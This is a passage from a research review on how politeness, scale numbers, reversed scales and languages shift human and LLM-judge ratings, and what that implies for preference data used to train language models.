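Information is higher when the listener can guess the true rating, and kindness is higher when the listener infers a good rating. Impression is higher when the listener believes the speaker has a particular balance of honesty and kindness. Length is a small penalty for longer phrases.

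For speakers who wanted to be both informative and kind, the estimated weights were 0.36 for information, 0.11 for kindness and 0.54 for impression. They seem to have softened criticism more to appear both honest and kind than to make the listener happy. The three terms have different units, so their weights are only roughly comparable. The full model explained 97% of the variation in people's choices, compared with 92% without the impression term. It was the only version that reproduced the strong preference for negation when a poem was truly bad.

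A listener who knows about politeness has to decide how much to discount a mild phrase. Suppose honest speakers say "not bad" only about poems worth two hearts, while kind speakers say it just as often about poems worth zero and about poems worth one. If all ratings and both kinds of speaker are equally common, "not bad" is equally likely to mean zero, one or two hearts, so the average is one, whereas a listener who assumes everyone is honest would infer two.

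Listeners also interpret negated positive words differently from negated negative words. According to *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals*, people tend to interpret "not happy" as sad but "not sad" as somewhere in the middle. A developer therefore can't get a value for "not bad" by reversing the value for "bad".

### Where training is protected

None of these experiments involved preference labels, so their relevance to training is an inference. A pairwise dataset records the preferred answer separately from the strength label, much as Marquis and colleagues recommend for forensic reports, so the label "slightly better" can't turn a preference for the first answer into one for the second.

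Under Llama 2's margin loss and NVIDIA's scaled loss, a poorly chosen number for "slightly better" changes how strongly training pushes the two answers' scores apart, but not which answer it favours. Soft labels would reverse the preference only if the developer assigned "slightly better" a probability below 50%.

When a written comment is a model's only information about quality, the model might interpret "not bad" as criticism, or "slightly better" as a sign that neither answer was good. Reading "not bad" as criticism underrates the answer if the annotator meant exactly what they wrote, while reading it literally overrates the answer if the annotator was softening criticism. Annotators have less reason to be polite about a model's answer than about a friend's poem, but they may still be polite out of habit.

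### Tests on language models

In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) tested how language models produce polite feedback, using Yoon and colleagues' scenarios and the same eight phrases. The models' choices correlated with people's at 0.75 for GPT-4o, 0.73 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.11 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. All of these models are now old. Llama 3.3 70B, the open model they examined most closely, preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad" for the worst performances when told to be both informative and kind, as people did.

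Models sometimes softened criticism even when told only to be informative. When given no goal, most behaved most like speakers trying to be both informative and kind, though GPT-4o behaved almost exactly as it did when told to be informative. A developer who uses a model to write critiques may therefore get softened language without asking for it.

Negation was much rarer when people and models could write freely. Of 1,248 such responses, 527 judged the performance with an adjective, as in Yoon and colleagues' study, and only 35 of those used negation to be polite. "Not bad" may therefore be uncommon in written feedback, although people can soften criticism in many other ways.

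*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) fits Yoon and colleagues' model to the choices of two groups of language models to estimate how they weigh information, kindness and impression. This too concerns what models say, and no one appears to have tested whether they interpret a person's mild praise as criticism, or whether training on such praise makes their answers worse. A first test could ask models how many hearts a speaker meant by "not bad" and compare their answers with the ratings for which people chose it.

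## How scale numbers change what the words mean

Raters often see a number beside each phrase, or a row of numbers with phrases only at its two ends. Survey researchers call each of these phrases and numbers a scale anchor. Changing the numbers can change how people understand the words, even when the words and the number of points stay the same. The numbers also affect language models that grade text.

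### Success in life on two ladders

In July 1988, interviewers in West Germany showed 1,032 adults a ladder with 11 rungs and asked how successful they had been in life. The bottom rung meant "not at all successful" and the top one "extremely successful". The rungs were numbered from 0 to 10 for 480 people and from −5 to +5 for the other 552. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, report that 34% of the first group chose a rung from 0 to 5, while 13% of the second group chose one of the matching rungs, −5 to 0.

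| Rungs | 0 to 10 | −5 to +5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below the middle | 14% | 4% |
| Middle (5 or 0) | 20% | 9% |
| Next two (6–7 or +1 to +2) | 34% | 32% |
| Top three (8–10 or +3 to +5) | 29% | 53% |
| Undecided | 3% | 2% |

With both ladders coded from 0 to 10, the average answer rose from 6.4 to 7.3.

Reluctance to give themselves a negative number may explain part of the shift in people's answers, but not all of it. That reluctance would mostly have moved answers from below the middle up to zero, but the share in the middle fell by more than half, and the whole distribution moved up.

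Schwarz and colleagues think the numbers changed what the bottom label meant. When the scale starts at 0, "not at all successful" means a lack of notable successes. When it starts at −5, a lack of success seems to belong at 0, so the bottom label must mean outright failure. Someone who has had neither successes nor failures therefore belongs near the bottom of the first scale but in the middle of the second, so the numbers in effect moved people's thresholds.

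To check that the result was reliable, the researchers repeated the experiment with 101 students, using an anonymous questionnaire. Half rated their own success and childhood happiness, and half rated their parents'. Comparing the two groups also helps test the reluctance explanation, because people have less reason to flatter their parents than themselves. If the effect came from vanity, it should have been weaker for parents.

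| Average rating, coded 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | −5 to +5 |
|---|---|---|
| Own success | 5.96 | 7.38 |
| Parents' success | 7.04 | 8.13 |
| Own childhood happiness | 6.17 | 8.08 |
| Parents' childhood happiness | 5.38 | 7.04 |

The shift was slightly smaller for parents, but not reliably so. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of vanity, but it does show that most of the shift remains when people rate someone else.

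The bottom label read "unsuccessful" for some students and "not so successful" for others. The researchers had expected the numbers to shift answers more with the vaguer wording, but the shift was about the same with both. They concluded that "unsuccessful" is just as ambiguous.

*The Numeric Values of Rating Scales* (Schwarz and Hippler, 1994) found the same effect when 412 adults rated six German politicians. The average was 4.9 on the 0 to 10 scale and 5.6 on the −5 to +5 scale. The effect was about as large by telephone as by mail, so people don't have to see the numbers to be influenced by them.

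### How other people read the answer

In the third experiment, Schwarz and colleagues tested how people interpret someone else's rating. They gave 22 students a short description of two men and each man's answer to a survey question. One man had rated his satisfaction with his health one point above the bottom of the scale. Some students saw this rating as 1 and others saw it as −4. Those who saw 1 guessed that he had visited a doctor 1.0 times in the past month, while those who saw −4 guessed 2.2 times. The other man had rated his success in exams two points above the bottom. Students guessed that he had failed 0.91 exams when the rating was shown as 2 and 1.73 when it was shown as −3.

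The sample is very small, but both differences are in the direction the explanation predicts. People who gave ratings avoided negative numbers unless things had gone badly, and people who read negative ratings assumed that they had. A reader who sees the original number can therefore allow for at least some of the shift, but not if a developer has converted −4 on one scale and 1 on the other to the same value.

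### Matching the numbers to the judgment

Schwarz and colleagues recommend a scale that starts at 0 for a quality that can be absent or present, and one that runs from negative to positive numbers for a choice between opposites. For example, they say −3 to +3 would fit better than 1 to 7 for a question about whether to cut or increase defence spending.

HelpSteer2 happens to follow this advice, rating single answers from 0 to 4 and comparisons from −3 to 3. The judge for Nemotron 3 Nano rated comparisons from 1 to 6, although the ends of that scale also stand for opposite verdicts.

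Signed numbers might create a different problem in comparisons, a bias toward the second answer. On HelpSteer2's scale, a negative number means the annotator prefers the first answer. If annotators hesitate to enter negative numbers, they will understate preferences for the first answer and overstate those for the second. The German experiments didn't include comparisons, so they didn't test this. A developer could check by showing annotators the same pairs in the opposite order.

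### Words at every point or only at the ends

The 1988 ladder had words only at its ends, so people had to work out what the other nine rungs meant from the numbers. Schwarz and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Krosnick and Berent in which scales with a label at every point gave more reliable answers than scales labeled only at the ends. More reliable answers are not necessarily closer to what people feel, since a rater can misuse a label the same way every time. But people probably rely less on the numbers to interpret a scale when every point has a label.

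Adding words also changes which points people choose. In a small experiment on ratings of work meetings, *Meeting effectiveness and inclusiveness* (2023) replaced one to five stars with five phrases from "Not Effective" to "Very Effective", and the distribution of ratings changed substantially. The experiment both changed the words and removed the stars, so it doesn't isolate the effect of labelling every point.

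The words at the ends of a scale also affect the answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several people who build systems for recommending posts and videos found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales, because a standard such as "worth your time" is easy to meet. Some surveys therefore use mostly superlatives. One YouTube survey offered "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Few people will call an ordinary good video absolutely outstanding, so the top point is kept for rare cases. This evidence comes from practitioners' experience rather than an experiment, but the German survey fits it in one respect, since only 3 to 4% of people placed themselves at "extremely successful" on either ladder.

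A more extreme phrase at the top of a preference scale would probably raise the threshold for choosing the strongest label. If a developer replaced "much better" with "far superior" and kept Llama 2's large margins, annotators would move some pairs from the top category to the one below. The margin for those pairs would drop from 3 to 2 even though nobody's opinion had changed. If the phrase were so extreme that annotators never chose it, the scale would have one fewer useful label.

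### Sixteen scales for the same texts

LLM judges usually receive their scale as a sentence in the prompt, so the numbers are easy to vary. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five recent models score the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. Each model scored every text on 16 scales, which had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, with or without negative numbers and with or without decimals.

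The researchers converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1 and compared scales that differed in only one feature. Changing that feature moved a score by about 0.1 on average. They also divided the range into three equal categories, such as not toxic, moderately toxic and extremely toxic, and counted how often a text changed category. A small move from 0.30 to 0.36 changes the category, but a larger one from 0.70 to 0.95 doesn't.

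About 20% of texts changed category when one feature of the scale changed. The share was 8 to 10% for sentiment, 13 to 15% for political leaning and 29 to 40% for toxicity. These percentages presumably include some changes that would occur even if a model scored the same text twice on the same scale. But random variation is unlikely to explain why toxicity categories changed so much more often.

Toxicity was also the only one of the three qualities that runs from absent to present. Sentiment and political leaning have opposite ends with a neutral middle, so negative numbers suit them. On scales that allowed decimals, the models put 12 to 22% of comments in the most toxic category when the numbers started at 0 or 1, and 47 to 52% when the scale included negative numbers.

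The models appear to have treated 0 as "not toxic" wherever it stood on the scale, even though the instructions in the prompt were to give the lowest score to a text without toxicity. If a model gives a harmless comment 0 on a scale from −5 to +5, the converted score is 0.5, which counts as moderately toxic. A mildly rude comment with a score of +2 becomes 0.7, which counts as extremely toxic. This resembles how the German respondents read the ladder, and it moves scores in the same direction.

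Adding or removing negative numbers changed the category of 16.3% of texts on whole-number scales and 24.4% on scales that allowed decimals. Most of the whole-number scales also had words such as "slightly" and "strongly" at the intermediate points, so the smaller effect could come from the fuller labelling or from the restriction to whole numbers.

### Explaining the criteria or explaining the numbers

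Jo and colleagues also tried a prompt with a rubric, a set of written criteria. For toxicity, the model first scored insults, threats, profanity and other elements separately and then gave an overall score. The rubric barely changed how much the scale mattered. More reasoning before the answer reduced the share of texts whose category changed with the sign of the scale by only 2.6 percentage points in three open models.

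In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) got better results with longer prompts. They combined ten models, four scales and three levels of prompt detail into 120 judges for each of two tasks, rating the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521. They then converted the judges' ratings to a scale from 1 to 7 and compared them with the average ratings of 10 to 15 people per sentence.

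On the scale from −3 to +3, the judges overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points. On the other three scales, their average deviation in either direction was between 0.10 and 0.13. Sentiment ratings did not have this problem on the −3 to +3 scale, as one would expect for a quality with two opposite ends. Across all scales, toxicity ratings deviated by 0.21 points with the shortest prompt and by 0.12 with the longest, which explained what each value on the scale meant and gave more examples.

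The two results are compatible if the judges' difficulty is turning a judgment into a number. A description of each value settles whether a harmless sentence should get −3 or 0, but a list of what counts as toxic doesn't. This explanation needs a direct test because the studies used different texts and mostly different models, and the longer prompts also contained examples.

The people in this study rated toxicity only from 1 to 7. Schwarz and colleagues' findings suggest that their ratings might also have moved up if they had used a scale from −3 to +3. The 0.31 points are therefore a deviation from how people use the 1-to-7 scale. People's ratings may also differ if they read the anchors in a second language.

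### Turning the scale upside down

Reversing a scale is a more severe test of whether a judge follows the words. In Kim, Kim and colleagues' *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), "5 = Excellent" becomes "1 = Excellent", and the other points are reversed in the same way. The criteria stay the same. A judge that follows the words will give an excellent answer 5 on the normal scale and 1 on the reversed one. To compare the two, the researchers convert the reversed score back:

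converted score = 6 − reversed score

If a judge gives an answer a 5 on both scales, the converted score is 1, the worst possible grade, even though the judge had just rated the answer excellent.

Judges also give inconsistent scores when nothing changes. The researchers therefore ran the normal scale twice and measured the share of scores that were identical. They then subtracted the share that were identical between the normal and reversed scales. The difference is the disagreement that reversal adds to a judge's ordinary inconsistency.

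These are the results for three of the seven judges on SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries of news articles:

| Judge | Identical scores, normal scale twice | Identical scores, normal and reversed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 25 points |

Reversing the scale affects Gemma more than GPT-5.4, even though their agreement between the two scales is similar, at 80.8% and 81.9%. Gemma almost always repeats its own scores when the scale stays the same, so reversal explains nearly all of its disagreement. GPT-5.4 gives a different score about 14% of the time even without reversal, so reversal adds little.

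The researchers tested seven judges on five benchmarks. Agreement dropped in 34 of the 35 judge-benchmark combinations, and by more than 2 percentage points in 30. Larger models weren't always less affected. A Qwen model with 122 billion parameters was more affected than one with 27 billion on four of the five benchmarks.

On SummEval, the scale numbers affected six of the seven judges least when they checked whether a summary's claims followed from the article, and most when they rated how coherent or relevant the summary was. Judges may rely less on the numbers when they have something definite to check. If so, judgments of how much better one answer is than another are probably among the more sensitive to the numbers, since there is no text to check them against.

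The correction has limits. For GPT-4o mini, the researchers also ran the reversed scale twice and found it slightly less repeatable than the normal one. Accounting for this lowered the drop from 25.2 to 23.4 points on the part of the data they used. The measure also counts only whether two scores are identical, so a one-point difference counts as much as a four-point one.

A large drop shows that the numbers influence the judge beyond the meaning of the words, but it doesn't prove that the judge's normal scores are wrong. High numbers usually mean high quality in ordinary text, so relying on that association helps a judge on a normal scale. Finding out whether the influence also does harm on such a scale requires comparing the judge's scores with human ratings.

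### Averaging both directions

Kim and colleagues propose scoring each answer on both the normal and the reversed scale, converting the reversed score back to the normal scale, and averaging the two. Suppose a judge tends to write numbers that are half a point too high, whatever they stand for. An answer that deserves a 4 gets 4.5 on the normal scale. On the reversed scale it deserves a 2 and gets 2.5, which converts to 3.5. The two errors cancel, so the average is 4.

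The errors cancel exactly only if the judge overshoots by the same amount on both scales. If the judge overshoots by half a point on the normal scale and by a full point on the reversed one, the scores are 4.5 and 3, which average 3.75 instead of 4.

Averaging improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark. On three other benchmarks, where the task was to pick the better of two answers, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations. The gains were mostly small. On SummEval, for example, Gemma's rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.394 to 0.408.

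These figures compare an average of two scores with a single score, and averaging can reduce random error even if both scores use the same scale. The researchers therefore compared the mixed average with the average of two normal scores and the average of two reversed scores, for four open models on five benchmarks. The mixed average did not clearly beat both in any of the 20 cases. On RewardBench, Gemma did 2.8 percentage points better with the mixed average than with two normal scores, but only 0.2 points better than with two reversed scores. Much of that improvement seems to have come from using reversed scores rather than from errors cancelling out.

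Averaging both directions is still useful when a developer doesn't know which direction suits a judge. But it requires two scores per answer instead of one, and scoring each answer twice on whichever scale works better may help about as much.

### Familiar and awkward ranges

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, contains evidence against a general effect of negative numbers. GPT-5-mini graded its own answers to six benchmarks on 13 score ranges, and the researchers converted the scores to a 0 to 100 scale. Replacing 0 to 5 with −5 to +5 changed the average by at most 1.8 points on any benchmark and lowered it on four of the six. In the German survey, the average had risen by the equivalent of 9 points.

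One reason may be that most answers were good. On the 0 to 5 range, GPT-5-mini gave the top score in 79% of cases. According to Schwarz and colleagues, negative numbers change what the bottom of the scale means, which matters little to a judge that mostly gives the top score. Mediocre answers would be a better test.

Many individual scores also changed more than the averages did. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, the average fell by only 1.2 points with the −5 to +5 range, but 21.4% of scores moved by more than 10 points. Across all benchmarks and ranges, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from their values on the 0 to 5 range. As in Jo and colleagues' study, some of this variation is probably ordinary inconsistency.

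Unfamiliar numbers caused much larger errors. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini's most common score was 7.0, which converts to 80 out of 100, although it usually gave the same kind of answer full marks on a normal scale. It seems to have chosen 7.0 over the actual maximum because 7.0 is a round number. Telling it to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer cut the share of scores more than 10 points off from 64.8% to 3.2% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard, because its requests are open-ended and it is less clear which answers deserve the maximum.

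Few developers would choose a range from 6.2 to 7.2, and common ranges usually have modest effects on average scores. Across all of Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges, scores deviated from human ratings by an average of 0.11 points on the seven-point scale (0.07 for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity). Vaugrante and Hagendorff consider most of the judges reliable. Even for toxicity, the judges were much closer to human ratings than two widely used toxicity classifiers, which were off by 0.82 and 1.03 points.

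In the worst cases, changing only the scale could move a judge's average toxicity rating by as much as 0.93 points. The 0.11 deviation is also for a judge's average, where ratings that are too high offset others that are too low. The typical error for a single sentence was larger, at 0.49 points, though part of that is noise in the human ratings.

### When a small shift matters for a reward

None of these studies trained a model on the scores, so we can only infer the effects on training from how rewards work. If a judge overrates every answer by 0.11 points, training doesn't change, because only the differences between rewards matter.

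A shift does change the differences between answers if it is larger for some answers than for others. Suppose a developer subtracts a toxicity rating from a helpfulness rating to get the reward. The judge rates toxicity from −3 to +3 but treats 0 as "not toxic", so its ratings run only from 4 to 7 when converted to a 1-to-7 scale.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 6 | 4.5 |
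| Correct toxicity rating | 3 | 1 |
| Correct reward | 3 | 3.5 |
| Compressed toxicity rating | 5 | 4 |
| Resulting reward | 1 | 0.5 |

The correct ratings favour B, but compression switches the preference to A, the more toxic answer. The judge has overrated the toxicity of both answers, and the preference switches because it overrated B's by one point more. This is an extreme case, since the average error in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study was far smaller. Rescaling the toxicity ratings to their usual spread before subtracting them would restore the correct preference here because the judge compressed the whole scale evenly, but it would not help if the judge compressed only part of the scale.

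Even a constant shift in scores matters when a developer uses a fixed cut-off. If the developer discards every answer with a toxicity rating above 3, a judge that adds 0.3 points to each rating will cause the loss of answers that should have scored between 2.7 and 3. A constant shift also matters when a developer changes the scale halfway through a project and then compares old scores with new ones, because the shift affects only one side of each comparison.

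Errors on single answers can matter even if they average zero. Rejection sampling, which Meta used for Llama 2, favours answers that the judge has overrated. Suppose a judge scores 16 equally good answers with independent, bell-curve errors that have a typical size of 0.49 points. The winner will be overrated by about 1.1 points on average. If the errors are random, the model gains little from the selection but learns nothing systematic from the errors. If the judge overrates a particular kind of answer because of its scale, the model will learn to produce more of that kind.

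Agreement between judges doesn't rule out scale effects. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, six models and twelve people scored answers on three scales. Each group's averaged scores were highly reliable on every scale, but how well the models matched the people depended on the scale. A scale can affect all the judges who use it in the same way, so to detect these effects, a developer has to score some of the same answers on a different scale.

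## The same scale in different languages and countries

In a 2001 survey by the Pew Research Center, Hispanic Americans reported more worry about new terrorist attacks than other respondents did. Everyone answered in English, which wasn't the first language of many Hispanic participants. De Langhe, Puntoni and colleagues (2011) point out in *The Anchor Contraction Effect in International Marketing Research* that the survey can't show whether Hispanic participants worried more or whether the language of the questions changed their answers.

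Two groups may give different ratings on the same scale because a verbal label can be stronger in one language than in another. The groups may also differ in response style, for example if one avoids the ends of any scale, or they may prefer different things. Developers who train on ratings from many countries would want to correct for differences in wording and response style, but keep differences in preference, which the ratings are supposed to record.

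### Emotional words in a second language

De Langhe and colleagues ran nine experiments with more than 1,000 bilingual people. In one, 120 people at two Brussels universities tasted a chocolate and rated feelings such as happiness, joy and excitement on scales from 1 to 7. About half were native speakers of Dutch and half of French, and each person got the scales in one of the two languages. The ratings averaged 3.02 in people's first language and 3.36 in their second. Stronger wording in either language can't explain the difference, because each was the first language of about half the participants.

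The researchers argue that people connect emotional words with personal memories, and that they usually have more of these memories, and more intense ones, in their first language. "Very happy" therefore feels weaker in a second language. The same mild pleasure is closer to this weaker anchor, so people choose a higher number.

| What people rated | Scale | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|---|
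| Film without words, ten emotions | 0 to 6 | 3.43 | 3.95 |
| Advertising image, "happy" | 0 to 6 | 2.76 | 3.60 |
| Printed advertisements, "emotional" | 1 to 9 | 4.33 | 4.79 |
| Printed advertisements, "bad" to "good" | 1 to 9 | 5.23 | 5.16 |
| Armchair, "I hate it" to "I love it" | distance from the middle, 0 to 4 | 1.39 | 2.03 |
| Armchair, "poorly made" to "well made" | distance from the middle, 0 to 4 | 1.75 | 1.68 |

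To test the explanation, the researchers asked 88 other people how much stronger each of the film's ten emotion words felt in Dutch than in English. The words with the largest difference had also produced the largest shift in ratings. The rank correlation was 0.73, although ten words are few for such a test.

Across the nine experiments, the shift ranged from 0.36 to 1.20 standard deviations. It appeared even when every point on the scale had a label, but that experiment had only 66 people and may have been too small to detect a partial reduction. Adding drawn faces to the scale removed the shift, as did adding red circles that became more intense from one end to the other. With the circles, the averages for the two languages went from 3.23 and 3.73 to 3.46 in both.

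Eight of the nine experiments involved students in the Netherlands who were proficient in English, so the size of the shift may differ in other groups. De Langhe and colleagues expect it to be smaller in people who speak their second language almost as well as their first.

Responses did not clearly shift for "good" or "well made", which are closer in meaning to "slightly better" than "happy" is. This suggests that comparison labels change little in a second language, though none of the experiments asked people to compare two answers. Ratings of single answers are at more risk of distortion if their anchors are emotional. On the "hate" to "love" scale, people's ratings were about 46% further from the middle in their second language. If every rating were stretched by this amount, a 2-point difference between two answers would become 2.9 points.

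The experiment with printed advertisements also varied the language of the advertisements. On the English scale, Dutch speakers rated the quality of Dutch advertisements at 4.96 on average and English ones at 5.35. On the Dutch scale, the averages were nearly equal, at 5.23 and 5.22. This result only just reached statistical significance and was one of several tests, so it may be due to chance. Annotators who read answers in their own language but see the labels in English would match the condition that produced the lowest ratings. In a comparison, however, both answers are usually in the same language, and a shift that affects both equally would cancel out.

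### Probability phrases in 17 languages

Budescu's group collected almost 11,000 responses in 24 countries and 17 languages for the study of climate reports mentioned earlier. Participants read eight sentences from the reports and gave a number for each probability phrase. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%, although its official meaning is above 90%.

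The researchers randomly assigned people to see the phrases either with a separate table of official meanings or with the numbers printed beside them. Without the printed numbers, fewer than 20% of estimates for the most extreme phrases matched the official meaning. Printing the numbers roughly doubled that share, but the share of matching estimates stayed below 50% for every phrase.

Budescu also reports that the printed numbers made interpretations more similar across languages. This is consistent with some of the differences between countries coming from the words but, as in Wintle and colleagues' experiment, people may have just copied the printed range.

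Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, asked 110 British and 84 Chinese psychology students what probability seven of the panel's phrases stood for. The official Chinese version of "unlikely" literally meant "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students gave it a probability of zero. The researchers replaced it with a better translation for the rest of their analysis.

Large differences remained between the Chinese and British students. The Chinese students' estimates were on average 20 points away from 50%, compared with 32 points for the British students. The Chinese students' median for "likely" was exactly 50%, which might mean that the Chinese word is closer to "possible". Only 6% of them put all seven phrases in the official order without ties, compared with 37% of the British students.

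The researchers then repeated the study with 185 people in parks in London and Jinan. The Chinese medians for "likely" and "very likely" were again 50% and 70%, so the earlier result was not limited to students. This time, the Chinese participants' estimates for "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely" were further from 50% than the British ones. A general habit of choosing middle values should have affected these phrases too, so that habit alone doesn't explain the Chinese answers well. The reversal may be partly due to British participants misreading the phrases. One woman in London said she would give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded very positive.

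Unlike the chocolate experiment, this study compared different people in different countries, so it can't show how much of the remaining difference is due to translation and how much to the readers.

### Middle answers and extreme answers

To study response style, researchers need ratings on many topics, since a group that chooses the middle on one question may have a moderate opinion about it. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* compared how 5,162 high school students from Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States answered 57 questions on seven-point scales. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than the Canadians and Americans, and the Americans chose the ends more often than the other three groups.

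In an older comparison summarised by MeasuringU, a research consultancy, American and Japanese participants rated inkblots on seven-point scales.

| Answer | American participants | Japanese participants |
|---|---|---|
| Either end of the scale | 19.2% | 13.6% |
| Neutral point | 17.4% | 23.2% |

Inkblots are a good choice for this purpose because neither group has an obvious reason to hold stronger opinions about them.

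If preference labels showed the same differences, the effect on the average training signal would be small. Suppose the second group chooses "better" instead of "significantly better" in 5.6 of every 100 comparisons. With Llama 2's large margins, each of these pairs gets a margin of 2 instead of 3, which lowers the group's average margin by 0.06. If the developer discards neutral judgments, 82.6 of every 100 comparisons remain from the first group and 76.8 from the second, so the second group contributes 48% of the data instead of half.

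Response style can also depend on the scale. MeasuringU describes a study in which Hispanic recruits to the US Navy were more than twice as likely as other recruits to choose the ends of a five-point scale, but not those of a ten-point scale. A correction estimated on one scale may therefore be wrong for another.

### How much people like their food

Food researchers face the same problem with the nine-point hedonic scale, which runs from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely" and dates from around 1950. In 1998 Yeh and colleagues compared how Americans, Chinese, Koreans and Thais used it. *Disconfirmation of Taste as a Measure of Trust in Brands*, a later paper on mineral water, reports that the Thai participants used a narrower range of the scale than the Americans. The Thai participants may have avoided the ends of the scale, the Thai phrase for "extremely" may be stronger than the English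 one, or they may have had milder opinions of the food. The range of answers alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations. According to the same paper, researchers in Albania don't use the scale because its labels are too hard to translate.

The scale has problems even within one language. By 1955 its developers knew that the distances between the labels were unequal, but Lim (2011) writes in *Hedonic scaling* that the scale was already so popular that nobody revised it. People also tend to avoid the end points, which in effect turns nine points into seven.

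Lim considers the scale suitable for its original purpose, finding out which of several foods people prefer, but not for comparing how much different people or groups like them. One reason, according to Snyder, Bartoshuk and colleagues (2014) in *Comparison of the Hedonic General Labeled Magnitude Scale*, is that "like extremely" can stand for different intensities in different groups. For preference data, this suggests that choices of the better answer can be comparable across countries even when the strength labels are not.

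Snyder and colleagues favour a scale that asks people to rate a food against the strongest liking or disliking they can imagine. Everyone gets the same instruction, but to compare groups we still have to assume that their strongest imaginable feelings are equally strong. Lim traces a similar assumption to the psychologist Gunnar Borg, who built a scale for physical effort on the idea that everyone's maximum effort feels the same. This assumption is easier to accept for physical effort than for how much better one answer is than another.

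### Rescaling with anchoring vignettes

A survey method called anchoring vignettes tries to correct for differences in how people use a scale. King and colleagues introduced it in 2004 with a question about how much say people have in their government's decisions. Respondents in China reported having more say than respondents in Mexico, even though Mexico held competitive national elections and China did not. Respondents also rated fictional people described in short vignettes. Chinese respondents placed themselves lower relative to these fictional people than Mexican respondents did.

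An adaptation to preference labels could use pairs of answers as the vignettes:

1. The developer chooses two reference pairs, one with a small difference in quality and one with a large difference.
2. Every annotator rates the strength of their preference for both reference pairs and for the new pairs, using the same scale.
3. The developer replaces each rating of a new pair with its position relative to that annotator's own ratings of the reference pairs.

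With two reference pairs there are five possible positions. A new pair can be below the small difference (1), equal to it (2), between the two (3), equal to the large difference (4) or above it (5). Suppose two groups use a scale from 0 to 6 and give these typical ratings:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference pair with a small difference | 2 | 1 |
| Reference pair with a large difference | 5 | 3 |
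| New pair | 4 | 3 |
| Position of the new pair | 3 | 4 |

In the original ratings, Group 1 seems to have the stronger preference. After rescaling, Group 2 does, because it considers the new difference as large as the large reference difference. The method doesn't depend on why Group 2 uses lower numbers, so it can correct for both translated words and response style.

The vignette method relies on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for everything else. Annotators might violate this assumption if they recognise the reference pairs as a test and judge them more carefully. Vignette equivalence means that everyone perceives the same level of quality in each vignette, or here the same difference in quality within each reference pair.

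Vignette equivalence is the harder assumption to defend for preferences. Suppose the large reference difference is between a blunt answer and a polite one, and Group 2 cares less about politeness. Its rating of 3 then accurately reports a moderate preference, as does its 3 for the new pair. Rescaling would raise the new pair to a strong preference and remove a real disagreement between the groups. Reference pairs that differ in something everyone values equally, such as whether a sum is correct, would be safer, but they would be less useful for judgments of tone or style if annotators use the labels differently for those judgments.

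Short scales also make it harder to compare new pairs with the reference pairs. With three strength labels, many new pairs will get the same label as a reference pair. Some annotators will give both reference pairs the same label, so their ratings of new pairs can't be placed clearly between the two. Some may even rate the reference pair with the small difference above the one with the large difference, just as many readers put probability phrases in the wrong order.

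### What a multilingual preference dataset would need

HelpSteer3's scores were mostly near 0 in the multilingual subset but near −2 and 2 in the others. This gap looks much larger than the few percentage points in the inkblot study, so national response styles are unlikely to explain all of it. That makes the causes NVIDIA suggested, such as different training at the two annotation companies, more plausible.

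An experiment could isolate the effect of the words by having bilingual annotators judge the same pairs of answers, with the strength labels randomly shown in one of their two languages. The people and the answers would be the same on average, so any consistent difference would have to come from the language of the labels. De Langhe and colleagues used this kind of design for ratings of single items rather than pairs. To measure differences between annotation companies, each company would have to label some of the same pairs.

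De Langhe and colleagues also recommend that researchers report the language of their materials. For preference data, this would mean recording each annotator's first language and the separate languages of the answers, guidelines and labels. A developer could then estimate the average shift in ratings from people working in a second language and subtract it. This would overcorrect some annotators' ratings and undercorrect others, because the shift probably depends on how well each person knows the language.

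### Annotators who may have no preference to report

All these corrections assume that annotators have a stable preference and that the scale distorts it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), cited earlier for its contradictory harm ratings, argues that many annotators have no such preference. It draws on 1960s research on political opinion, in which people who answered the same question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers.

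Part of their evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated language models' answers on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 683 cases where one person had rated two very similar exchanges, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent in 56% of their own cases. This is hard to reconcile with the overall 20% unless a relatively small group of more consistent people supplied most of the cases, or the median excludes people who were never inconsistent.

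In 44 of the 136 cases, the message, the answer and the model were identical. The researchers sorted these cases by their probable cause.

| Probable cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello" received 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 |
| Confusion about the task | 4 | An answer that only repeated the message received 47 and 1 |
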